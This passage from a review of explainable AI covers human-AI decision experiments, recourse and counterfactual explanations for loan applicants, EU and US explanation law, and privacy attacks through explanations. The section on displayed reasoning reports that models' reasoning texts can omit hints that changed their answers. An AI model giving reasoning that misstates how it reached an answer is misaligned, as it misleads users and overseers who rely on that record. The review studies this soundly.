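Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

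In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations. This comparison was not randomised, so another difference between the studies may be responsible. The AI was also usually better than people at decision tasks, so explanations could have produced the gain just by making people agree with it more often. The analysis reports no corresponding improvement over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, but it does report one for studies in which they handled different parts of the task.

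### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In 2025, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how three features of chatbot answers affect people's reliance on them. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or its explanation contained an inconsistency. A reader can spot an inconsistency, like the wall in the maze, without knowing the answer.

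Sources also give people something to check, but how often people check them is less clear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that surprisingly little research has examined whether people seek out the evidence behind AI advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

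A more encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions, as Bansal and colleagues had.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
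| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped in both kinds of case. The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read these explanations did better than the AI alone. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were at most two sentences long, and a fuller argument may give readers more steps to check. That may be why the results differ, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

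*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not easily check the answer. High school graduates judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each version had 25 participants, who earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
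|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning texts make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Participants also found it the most helpful.

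Showing arguments on both sides was the most promising version, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, each version produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point improvement amounts to about seven judgements. People may also respond differently to arguments from models stronger than DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that produced the reasoning.

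Warnings and signs of uncertainty can make people more cautious about a model's advice without making them better at judging when to rely on it. In an experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Palod and colleagues report that these measures reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

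### Is displayed reasoning faithful?

Many chatbots display reasoning before or alongside an answer, and users may take it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Researchers can test whether the record is accurate by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the record is incomplete. Palod and colleagues cite several studies showing that models' reasoning is not always faithful, and others in which correct reasoning and correct answers were only loosely related.

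OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users of their leading commercial models a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original.

Whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer matters less when the user can check the argument. A valid proof is good evidence for its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion another way. But if a model rated a loan applicant partly on their name and mentioned only their income in its explanation, the loan officer would see no reason to overrule it.

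Some researchers have instead shown non-experts an analysis of the model's internals. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, used a second AI model to describe such analyses in plain language. In a study with 18 computer science students, even novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly. The study did not test whether this helped anyone decide when to accept an answer. The descriptions can also be wrong, as only 87% to 92% of the claims about input attributions passed the researchers' checks against the underlying data.

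### Designing the interface

One simple change is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this, along with warnings about unusual cases, and their last two experiments support both ideas. Raees and Papangelis also list "cognitive forcing", making people stop and think before they accept advice, among the measures that improved reliance. But in an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, cognitive forcing made people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and people performed best with the designs they liked least.

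Interfaces should probably show a few inputs instead of a long ranking. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The most useful inputs are often those the decision-maker can check or knows more about than the model does. Suppose the loan officer knows that one of the applicant's two missed payments was the bank's mistake. If the explanation shows the contribution of missed payments, the officer can see that correcting the mistake would be enough to get the loan approved. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) has adapted SHAP for a similar purpose, to highlight information that complements what the person already uses.

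The wording of an explanation also matters, since the child-welfare screeners found their model's features confusing. "Two missed payments since March" is easier to check against a bank statement than a feature name and a decimal.

People often want to know why the model gave one answer instead of another, and showing them the case for each can explain this. It can also make them doubt the AI's answer, which is useful only if they can then find a better one. Bansal and colleagues showed the case for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

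Sometimes it is best to show no explanation. If a person can judge the case quickly, or if checking the explanation would take as long as doing the task, the model's answer and confidence may be enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. This would keep the internals available for difficult cases without distracting people on routine ones.

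Most of this advice is based on experiments with people who had little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. An organisation should therefore test an interface on its own staff, using past cases with known outcomes and including enough model errors to measure how often staff catch them.

### Learning from a better model

When a model outperforms its users, they may want to learn from it as well as follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came across such learning by accident in a pilot study where participants guessed each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Participants who had seen the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments guessed closer to its predictions than other participants did. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's simple rules, such as $1,000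 per square foot.

The model was more accurate than people on ordinary apartments, so learning its rules would probably help people price those. But people who learned to add $350,000 for every bathroom would also overprice the apartment with three bathrooms. Before using a model to teach, someone needs to check which of its rules are sound and where they stop working.

To test what people have learned, researchers need to compare how well they decide without the model before and after training, because accuracy with the model's help doesn't show learning. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results do not cover learning or the retention of skills. People can take longer to study an explanation in training than when making everyday decisions. Ten minutes is too long for a single loan, but may be worth it if the explanation improves a loan officer's judgement of the next thousand.

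## Reasons for people affected by a decision

A loan officer sees hundreds of explanations and can learn from them, but an applicant usually sees only one, after the decision. To understand a refusal, the applicant needs the main reasons in plain words. To contest it, they need to know which data the lender used, so that they can point out a wrong entry or an input the lender had no right to use. To get a different result next time, they need to know what to change and by how much.

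### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Suppose the lender lowers its limit and now approves only applicants who score 0.50 or less. Its formula hasn't changed, so the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments still scores 0.80. Compared with the average applicant, missed payments add 0.30 to this score and debt adds 0.12.

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of this applicant whom the lender would approve. There are many such versions, so most methods look for the one closest to the real applicant:

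$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le 0.50$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is the changed record, $f$ is the score and $d$ is a measure of distance. Suppose one missed payment and 0.10 of debt ratio each count as a distance of 1. The closest approved record then has no missed payments and the same debt ratio, at a distance of 2. This explanation is correct, but the applicant can't act on it today.

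Recourse adds that restriction. It is the least costly change that the applicant can actually make and that changes the decision:

$$\min_{x'\in A(x)}\ c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le 0.50$$

$A(x)$ is the set of records that the applicant could reach, and $c$ is the money, time or effort it would take to reach them. This applicant earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,500 of it on debt. Suppose one of the applicant's two missed payments drops out of the lender's 12-month count in three months, the other drops out in nine, and the applicant misses no more. The last two columns express $c$ in months of waiting for two people, one of whom finds it harder to reduce debt than the other.

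| When the applicant returns | Missed payments counted | Highest debt ratio approved | Cut needed in monthly debt payments | Cost if cutting $100 is as hard as waiting one month | Cost if it is as hard as waiting two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 0 | $1,500 | 15 | 30 |
| In three months | 1 | 1/3 | $500 | 8 | 13 |
| In nine months | 0 | 2/3 | None | 9 | 9 |

The first person should cut their debt payments to $1,000 and return in three months. The second should wait nine months. The lender doesn't know which kind of person it is dealing with, so it would do better to offer both options than to calculate a single best one.

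### Why an attribution is not advice

The attributions for this applicant correctly rank missed payments first, but the applicant can only wait for those to expire. The applicant can reduce their debt, but would have to bring it to zero to get the loan today. The attributions do not show this because they compare the applicant with the average applicant, not with the approval limit. Lowering the debt ratio to the average of 0.30 would remove debt's whole contribution of 0.12, leaving a score of 0.68, which is still too high for approval.

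An attribution can even draw attention away from the change that would help. Another applicant has a debt ratio of 0.05 and two missed payments, and scores 0.53. Debt contributes −0.15, so it appears to count in this applicant's favour. Yet paying off the remaining debt would lower the score to exactly 0.50, and the lender would approve the loan.

A recourse calculation uses only the model's formula, so it can miss how changing one input affects the others. For example, an applicant who spends all their savings on paying down debt may then miss a payment, which adds 0.20 to the score. Accounting for this requires knowledge of cause and effect that the model doesn't contain.

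### If the model changes before the applicant returns

Suppose the second person waits nine months, as advised, and the lender retrains its model in the meantime. The new formula is the alternative from the earlier comparison, which adds 0.03, 1.00 × the debt ratio and 0.10 × the number of missed payments. With no missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.5, the old formula would have given 0.40, but the new one gives 0.53, so the lender refuses again.

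Changing the limit has the same effect. When the limit was 0.65, the original applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment. Anyone who got that advice and returned after the change would score 0.60 and fail.

The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would then have to lend to some people whom its new model scores as too risky, which could be expensive if it retrained because borrowers had begun to default more often. Building a margin into the advice would be cheaper. With no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.47 satisfies both formulas, so advising a small reduction in debt as well as the wait would have protected the applicant. However, the lender can calculate this margin only for changes it can foresee. At the least, it should date the advice and say that the model may change.

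### The right to an explanation in the European Union

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating company, had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation.

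The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right's main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that the company must concisely and intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the calculation is complex. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough.

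The judgment also suggests that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it concerns the decision already made, so it doesn't protect an applicant whose lender later retrains the model.

A counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision either. If the lender says only that a lower debt ratio would have helped, the applicant can't tell whether it also used their age or address. The Court requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the company used and, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used". To check whether those data are correct, people can use their separate right to access them.

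These rules apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, a condition the Court had already interpreted broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The rules may therefore still apply when a loan officer signs the refusal, if the officer nearly always follows the score.

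### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a second right, which applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. Under *Article 86*, people can ask an organisation that used certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a person made the decision with a model's help. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses.

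Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force. It postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2, 2027, but did not amend Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to check the date of each provision instead of assuming that all of them were postponed.

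Read literally, the Act already gives people this right. But the postponed part of the Act includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present model might therefore avoid the duty for years, and it is unclear whether ordinary retraining would count as a significant change. Until a court settles these points, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

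### Adverse action notices in the United States

American law is narrower but more specific about what a refused borrower must receive. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit or takes other adverse action on an application or account must send a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), the reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

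Lenders can use sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) says that, in many circumstances, lenders that use AI or complex credit models cannot simply rely on that list. Suppose a model penalises frequent job changes, and the nearest item on the list is a short time with the present employer. Ticking that box would give the wrong reason to an applicant who has been in the same job for three years.

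The example lender could write "two missed payments in the last 12 months" and "debt payments take half of your income". Someone whose bank had recorded a payment wrongly would know what to dispute. But applicants couldn't tell from these reasons that they would be approved in three months if their debt payments fell to a third of their income, so a notice can be specific and accurate without offering recourse.

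The bureau changed Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. None concerns these notices, but one limits what an applicant can do with them. The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others, whatever the lender intended. An applicant may still learn that a particular factor counted against them, but can no longer use the regulation to challenge that factor solely because of its disparate impact.

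This matters for newer kinds of data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. It adds that when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. At the state level, Colorado's new AI rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

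### Trade secrets

Companies have some reason to worry that explanations will reveal their models. Two of the original applicant's options lie exactly on the lender's limit: no debt with two missed payments, and a debt ratio of one third with one. A competitor who knew that the formula was linear could draw a line through these two points. The lender approves an applicant whenever

$$3\times\text{debt ratio}+\text{missed payments}\le 2$$

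The competitor could now reproduce every decision, though not the scores. Copying a model with hundreds of inputs and curved boundaries would take far more explanations, but researchers have studied how to copy models using counterfactual explanations. Rounding the advice makes copying harder. If the lender recommended a debt ratio of 30% instead of one third, it would hide the precise limit and give the applicant a small margin.

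The Court of Justice held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company doesn't have to publish its algorithm to give a meaningful explanation, so the person's interest in an explanation and the company's interest in secrecy conflict less often than companies suggest.

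### Gaming

Gaming means changing an input without changing what the input is supposed to measure. An applicant could borrow from a relative to pay off a bank loan. Their recorded debt ratio would fall and their score would improve, but they would be no more likely to repay. If many applicants did this, a low debt ratio would predict repayment less well, and the lender's model would become less accurate.

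Paying off debt out of income, by contrast, probably does make repayment easier, so the lender should want applicants to do it. The lender can reduce gaming by choosing inputs that are hard to fake and checking them, for instance by asking for bank statements. Secrecy is a poor substitute, since applicants who can afford an adviser may learn what works anyway.

But resistance to gaming can conflict with recourse. A model based only on facts that nobody can change, such as age or events long past, would be very hard to game, but a refused applicant could do nothing to get a different decision.

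### Leakage of training data

An explanation can also reveal information about other people by helping with a membership inference attack, in which someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, a successful attack reveals that the person has it.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed how attributions can help such an attacker. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples. Near the boundary, small changes to the inputs affect the output more, and gradient attributions tend to vary more from one feature to the next. The attacker therefore measures this variation,

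$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution, and guesses that a record was in the training data if the result is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Attributions of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give 0.02, so the attacker guesses that the record was used. Attributions of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 give 1.26, so the attacker guesses that it wasn't.

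This attack wouldn't work on the example lender, whose formula has the same gradient for every applicant. In experiments on synthetic data, the attack failed when there were few features, worked better as the number grew, and then became less effective once the model could no longer learn the data well. Methods that average over many altered inputs, such as SmoothGrad, leaked less information. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of unrealistic inputs, which can also make the explanations less faithful.

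Explanations that show people the most influential training examples are far riskier, because they disclose records directly. In experiments on data with many features, asking for enough explanations revealed almost the entire training set. Records from minorities were at particular risk, since unusual examples tend to influence a model more. A lender can use such methods internally but shouldn't show the results to applicants.

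In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) built a stronger attack and tested it on 15 explanation methods. With default settings, some leaked up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier research had reported. They then tried adding noise to the explanations, limiting extreme attributions, and masking. These measures cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most about 3.3% on average.

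That is encouraging, but the experiments used image classifiers, and a small average loss could still matter to an individual applicant. If the lender added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the original applicant's attributions, 0.30 and 0.12, their order would reverse about one time in ten, and the lender would then name the wrong factor as the main reason. An American lender must describe its reasons accurately, so it would need to use this defence carefully.

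Explanations given for recourse can also leak information about the training data. Ben Hmida and colleagues cite Pawelczyk and colleagues, who used counterfactual explanations for membership inference (working out whether a person's record was in the training data), and Yang and colleagues, whose method gives counterfactuals a mathematical privacy guarantee. The risk depends largely on who can request explanations. An applicant who gets one explanation of their own record learns little about anyone else, but an online tool that lets anybody submit thousands of invented records and explains each result is much more exposed.

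### Choosing a flattering explanation

An organisation that explains its own decisions has an interest in how they look. Attribution methods can disagree about which input mattered most, so a lender could run several and show the result that is easiest to defend. It can also choose which of several true counterfactuals to show.

Suppose the lender adds 0.10 to the score of anyone from certain postcodes. An applicant from one of them has a debt ratio of 0.3 and one missed payment, and scores 0.58. The score would have been 0.38 without the missed payment, or 0.48 with a postcode that added nothing. Either change would have led to approval, but if the lender mentioned only the missed payment, the applicant would think the refusal was entirely their own doing.

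Requiring the lender to disclose which personal data it used would reveal that it used the postcode. The lender could also commit to an explanation method before seeing any results, use the same method for everyone, and let an auditor recompute a sample of the explanations. The auditor would need access to the model, because carefully chosen explanations can be consistent with a much fairer model than the one the lender used.

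The Austrian customer's case shows why independent checks matter. The operator refused her a €10 contract because of her credit assessment, yet the information she later received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her the formula, the values assigned to her data, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The list could expose other people's data, so under the Court's ruling it would go to the authority or court first, as a trade secret would.

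## How the needs differ

Refused applicants often have a legal right to an explanation. However, when researchers ask organisations who sees their explanations, the organisations usually name their own engineers.

### What practitioners report

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools but who hoped such tools would help with debugging, monitoring, internal audits and answering customers. The rest described how their organisations already used explanations. Attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and engineers were the most common users. Of the eight deployments the study lists in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served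 the people the decisions were about.

Interviewees said they kept explanations in-house because the explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some might reveal private data. One research scientist said that executives had pushed for explainability, though it sometimes became a formality.

Decker and colleagues interviewed 36 people in nine roles, mostly in industrial companies. Data scientists who favoured explanation methods already used them heavily in evaluation, to debug models and trace particular errors. But these methods often didn't help them decide whether a model was ready to deploy, which was the most important decision. For monitoring, interviewees mainly described features they wanted, such as an indication of how urgent an error is and a recommended action. They disagreed about who would do the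 monitoring. Some would watch only a business measure, such as throughput, and investigate the model if that measure fell.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 language processing experts, five of them at universities, out of 94 contacted. Nine gave only reasons for using explanations that the researchers classed as justifying a model's outputs, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations. Eleven were dissatisfied with the methods they had. They wanted explanations that were faithful and easy to understand, and some complained that computing them took too long for live use. Most relied on SHAP or LIME, which they found infeasible for large language models.

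These answers don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that engineers mostly use explanations for debugging, because Bhatt and colleagues asked who used the explanations, while Dhaini and colleagues asked why people wanted them. For example, an engineer who computes attributions to reassure a client fits both findings.

The most recent figures come from a survey of 34 people with experience of post hoc methods, reported by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Respondents could choose more than one goal. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each chosen by 58.8%, debugging by 52.9%, and complying with regulations by 8.8%. Only six respondents worked in industry, so the low figure for compliance is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. About three quarters said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44.1% did not know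 how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

### What small samples can show

Interviews with 15 or 20 people are a good way to find out what kinds of need exist. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), based on 20 interviews, cites research showing that new themes often stop appearing after 9 to 17 interviews. If 20% of practitioners share a concern, 15 interviews with randomly chosen practitioners have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance is 54% if only 5% share it. A sample spread over many roles is weaker because it may include only a few people in each role. The Siemens study, for example, included just one domain expert.

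Small samples are much worse at measuring how common a need is. Even if the 34 survey respondents had been a random sample, a result of 53% would be consistent with a true figure between about 37% and 69%. Trust and debugging differ by only two respondents. The difference between debugging and compliance is too large to be chance, but it may reflect who answered the survey. The other samples were not random either. Most of the organisations that described their deployments to Bhatt and colleagues belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. None of these four studies was designed to interview people affected by a model's decisions.

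It is hard to say whether these needs have changed since 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, covering fairness, privacy and safety as well as explainability. It reports that awareness had grown and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners still lacked training, support from their organisations and tools suited to their particular applications. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, while three observed people at work and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of this evidence is self-reported.

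The audience for explanations may have widened. In the 2026 survey, 61.8% of respondents intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts. But these figures describe intentions, mostly of academics, and the studies differ too much in their participants and questions to measure a trend. The studies also provide little evidence about the newest uses. Only four of the 34 survey respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations. That is too few to show how developers of large language models use it in audits.

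### Comparing the uses

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches methods to four kinds of people: developers, those who use a model's outputs, those who check the model and those who are subject to its decisions. For example, it recommends sparse autoencoders for developers and counterfactual explanations for the other three groups. But one developer can have quite different needs when choosing training data and when tracing a fault, so the table compares uses instead of people. The times are rough estimates, and most uses need several of the properties to some degree. Stability means the explanation stays much the same when the data sample or random seed changes. Actionability means the explanation helps someone do something.

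| Use | Who asks | About what | How soon they need an answer | Property that matters most | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | Developer, with domain experts | A feature set | Days or weeks | Stability | Accuracy after dropping features, compared with dropping random ones |
| Choosing training data | Developer | A set of examples | Days | Cost | Behaviour after retraining, compared with removing random examples |
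| Comparing versions | Developer | A change to a model | Hours or days | Stability | Share of known differences that the comparison reveals |
| Testing before release | Reviewer | A model | Days or weeks | Faithfulness | Planted faults found, and false alarms on sound models |
| Monitoring | Team that runs the model | A stream of inputs and outputs | Under a second to a day | Cost | Missed faults and false alarms at a given cost |
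| Tracing a failure | Engineer | A change in behaviour, or one bad output | Hours or days | Faithfulness | Whether the failure stops when the team removes the suspected cause |
| Deciding with a model's help | Decision-maker | One output | Seconds or minutes | Readability | Wrong outputs overruled and right ones accepted |
| Responding to a decision | Affected person | One output | Days or weeks | Actionability | Errors corrected, and approvals among people who followed the advice |

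### Where the needs conflict

A complete and accurate explanation of a model can be too long for a person to read. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with 500 decision trees, each ending in 64 possible results. A full description of the model would take 32,000 rules. An auditor could run those rules on a computer and reproduce any decision, but an applicant could do nothing with them. Three short reasons would serve the applicant better, though they would leave out most of how the trees combine. The lender can reduce this conflict between completeness and readability by keeping the full rules and deriving the short reasons from them, so that an auditor can check the reasons against the rules.

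Orgad and colleagues treat understandability and faithfulness as separate properties. The distinction matters to developers too, because a statement such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" may be true of a neural network without telling them what to repair.

A stable summary can hide the case an engineer is looking for. Suppose a bug makes the lender's software read a blank income field as zero, which adds 0.40 to the scores of 50 out of 10,000 applicants. Averaged over all applicants, this adds only 0.002, so income could stay near the bottom of the importance ranking every month. The ranking would still correctly show a manager what drives most decisions, but the engineer needs to see those 50 applicants.

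Looking at cases one by one is impractical for large datasets. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study detects drivers' facial expressions in video. Its engineers could use heatmaps to check whether the model had relied on the mouth to detect a smile in a single video. They could not do this for 100 million frames, and averaging the heatmaps produced nothing meaningful. They considered grouping similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to interpret each group.

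Uses differ in how quickly they need an explanation and in what it should show. An insurer in the same study wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. It used influence functions, but these were too slow for customers. When the insurer let the calculation finish, many of the most influential drivers were outliers who affected everyone's predictions, so they were no use to a customer who wanted to see similar drivers. An auditor checking the training data could wait overnight for the results and might find a list of unusual records useful.

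An auditor would also need a reproducible result, since someone may challenge it a year later. An engineer who tries twenty ideas in an afternoon can tolerate a few misleading explanations, because the next experiment will expose them. Moshkovitz and colleagues accordingly suggest prioritizing robustness in regulatory audits and computational efficiency in interactive debugging.

### Separating what people know from what they want

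People's job titles don't always show which of these needs they have. A doctor and a patient may both count as "end users" of a diagnostic model, although they know different things and want to use its output for different purposes. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) therefore describes a person's knowledge separately from their needs.

In their framework, knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (how to use tools) or personal (lived experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know nothing about model training but a lot about why people in their neighbourhood miss payments. The framework divides needs into three levels. The top level consists of two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging a model, complying with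 rules, learning about a subject and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable, which can serve several objectives.

This separation matters because people with the same objective may have very different knowledge. A statistician who is refused a loan could easily read the lender's formula but, like any other applicant, still wants to find an error or learn how to get approved. A loan officer with no training in machine learning may notice that the model keeps counting payments that the bank lost. The officer is debugging the model, though a scheme based on roles would probably assign that work to developers and give the officer no way to report the problem. A designer could use the person's objective to decide what an explanation should contain, and their knowledge to decide how to express it.

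The framework can also help researchers choose participants. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in a study that mainly depends on formal medical knowledge, but would be poor substitutes in one that depends on years of experience with patients.

Suresh and colleagues used the framework to code 58 papers on interpretability. Debugging and justifying decisions each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and learning how one's data are used in six. The papers on the last two objectives mostly argued that people have these needs and offered few methods for meeting them. The coding shows that the categories fit the research literature, but not whether designers who use them produce better explanations.

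Suresh and colleagues left persuading the user out of their framework, although it came up as an aim in the papers, because the company imposes that aim and the framework describes what people themselves need. This distinction matters when interpreting surveys in which practitioners say they want to "enhance trust". An applicant wants to know whether the lender deserves trust, while the lender may simply want to be trusted. Some of the experiments with decision-makers found that explanations made people accept more of a model's wrong outputs, which can serve the lender's aim.

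### How to judge interpretability research

Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether interpretability research is succeeding. Orgad and colleagues want to judge it by the actions it makes possible, rating work on how concretely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. A paper would rate high if it identified which parts of a network to change, changed them and showed that this worked better than prompting or fine-tuning, and low on both criteria if it only said that its findings could inform safety research.

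They argue that current incentives work against this because researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged the paper as not actionable enough.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has an earlier problem because researchers build methods before defining what an explanation should achieve. They used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers from three major machine learning conferences. By this classification, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the team checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. They want each paper to state what it explains and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute.

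They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, well before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had clear measures of progress, such as accuracy on shared benchmarks, and explanation research has nothing comparable.

Some uses of interpretability can be evaluated by measuring the results of the actions they inform, without a definition of explanation. One study used influence functions to choose demonstrations for training a robot and showed that the retrained robot succeeded more often. In monitoring, a team can count missed faults and false alarms.

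Counting actions works less well for audits. An audit that correctly finds nothing wrong may change no decision, even if the same audit would have stopped a faulty model. A wrong explanation can also lead to action, such as when it persuades a developer to delete a sound feature. To judge an audit method, researchers have to define the faults it should reveal, plant some of them and see how many it finds. Definitions matter even more for applicants' rights, because a court has to decide whether an explanation was adequate, regardless of what the applicant does with it.

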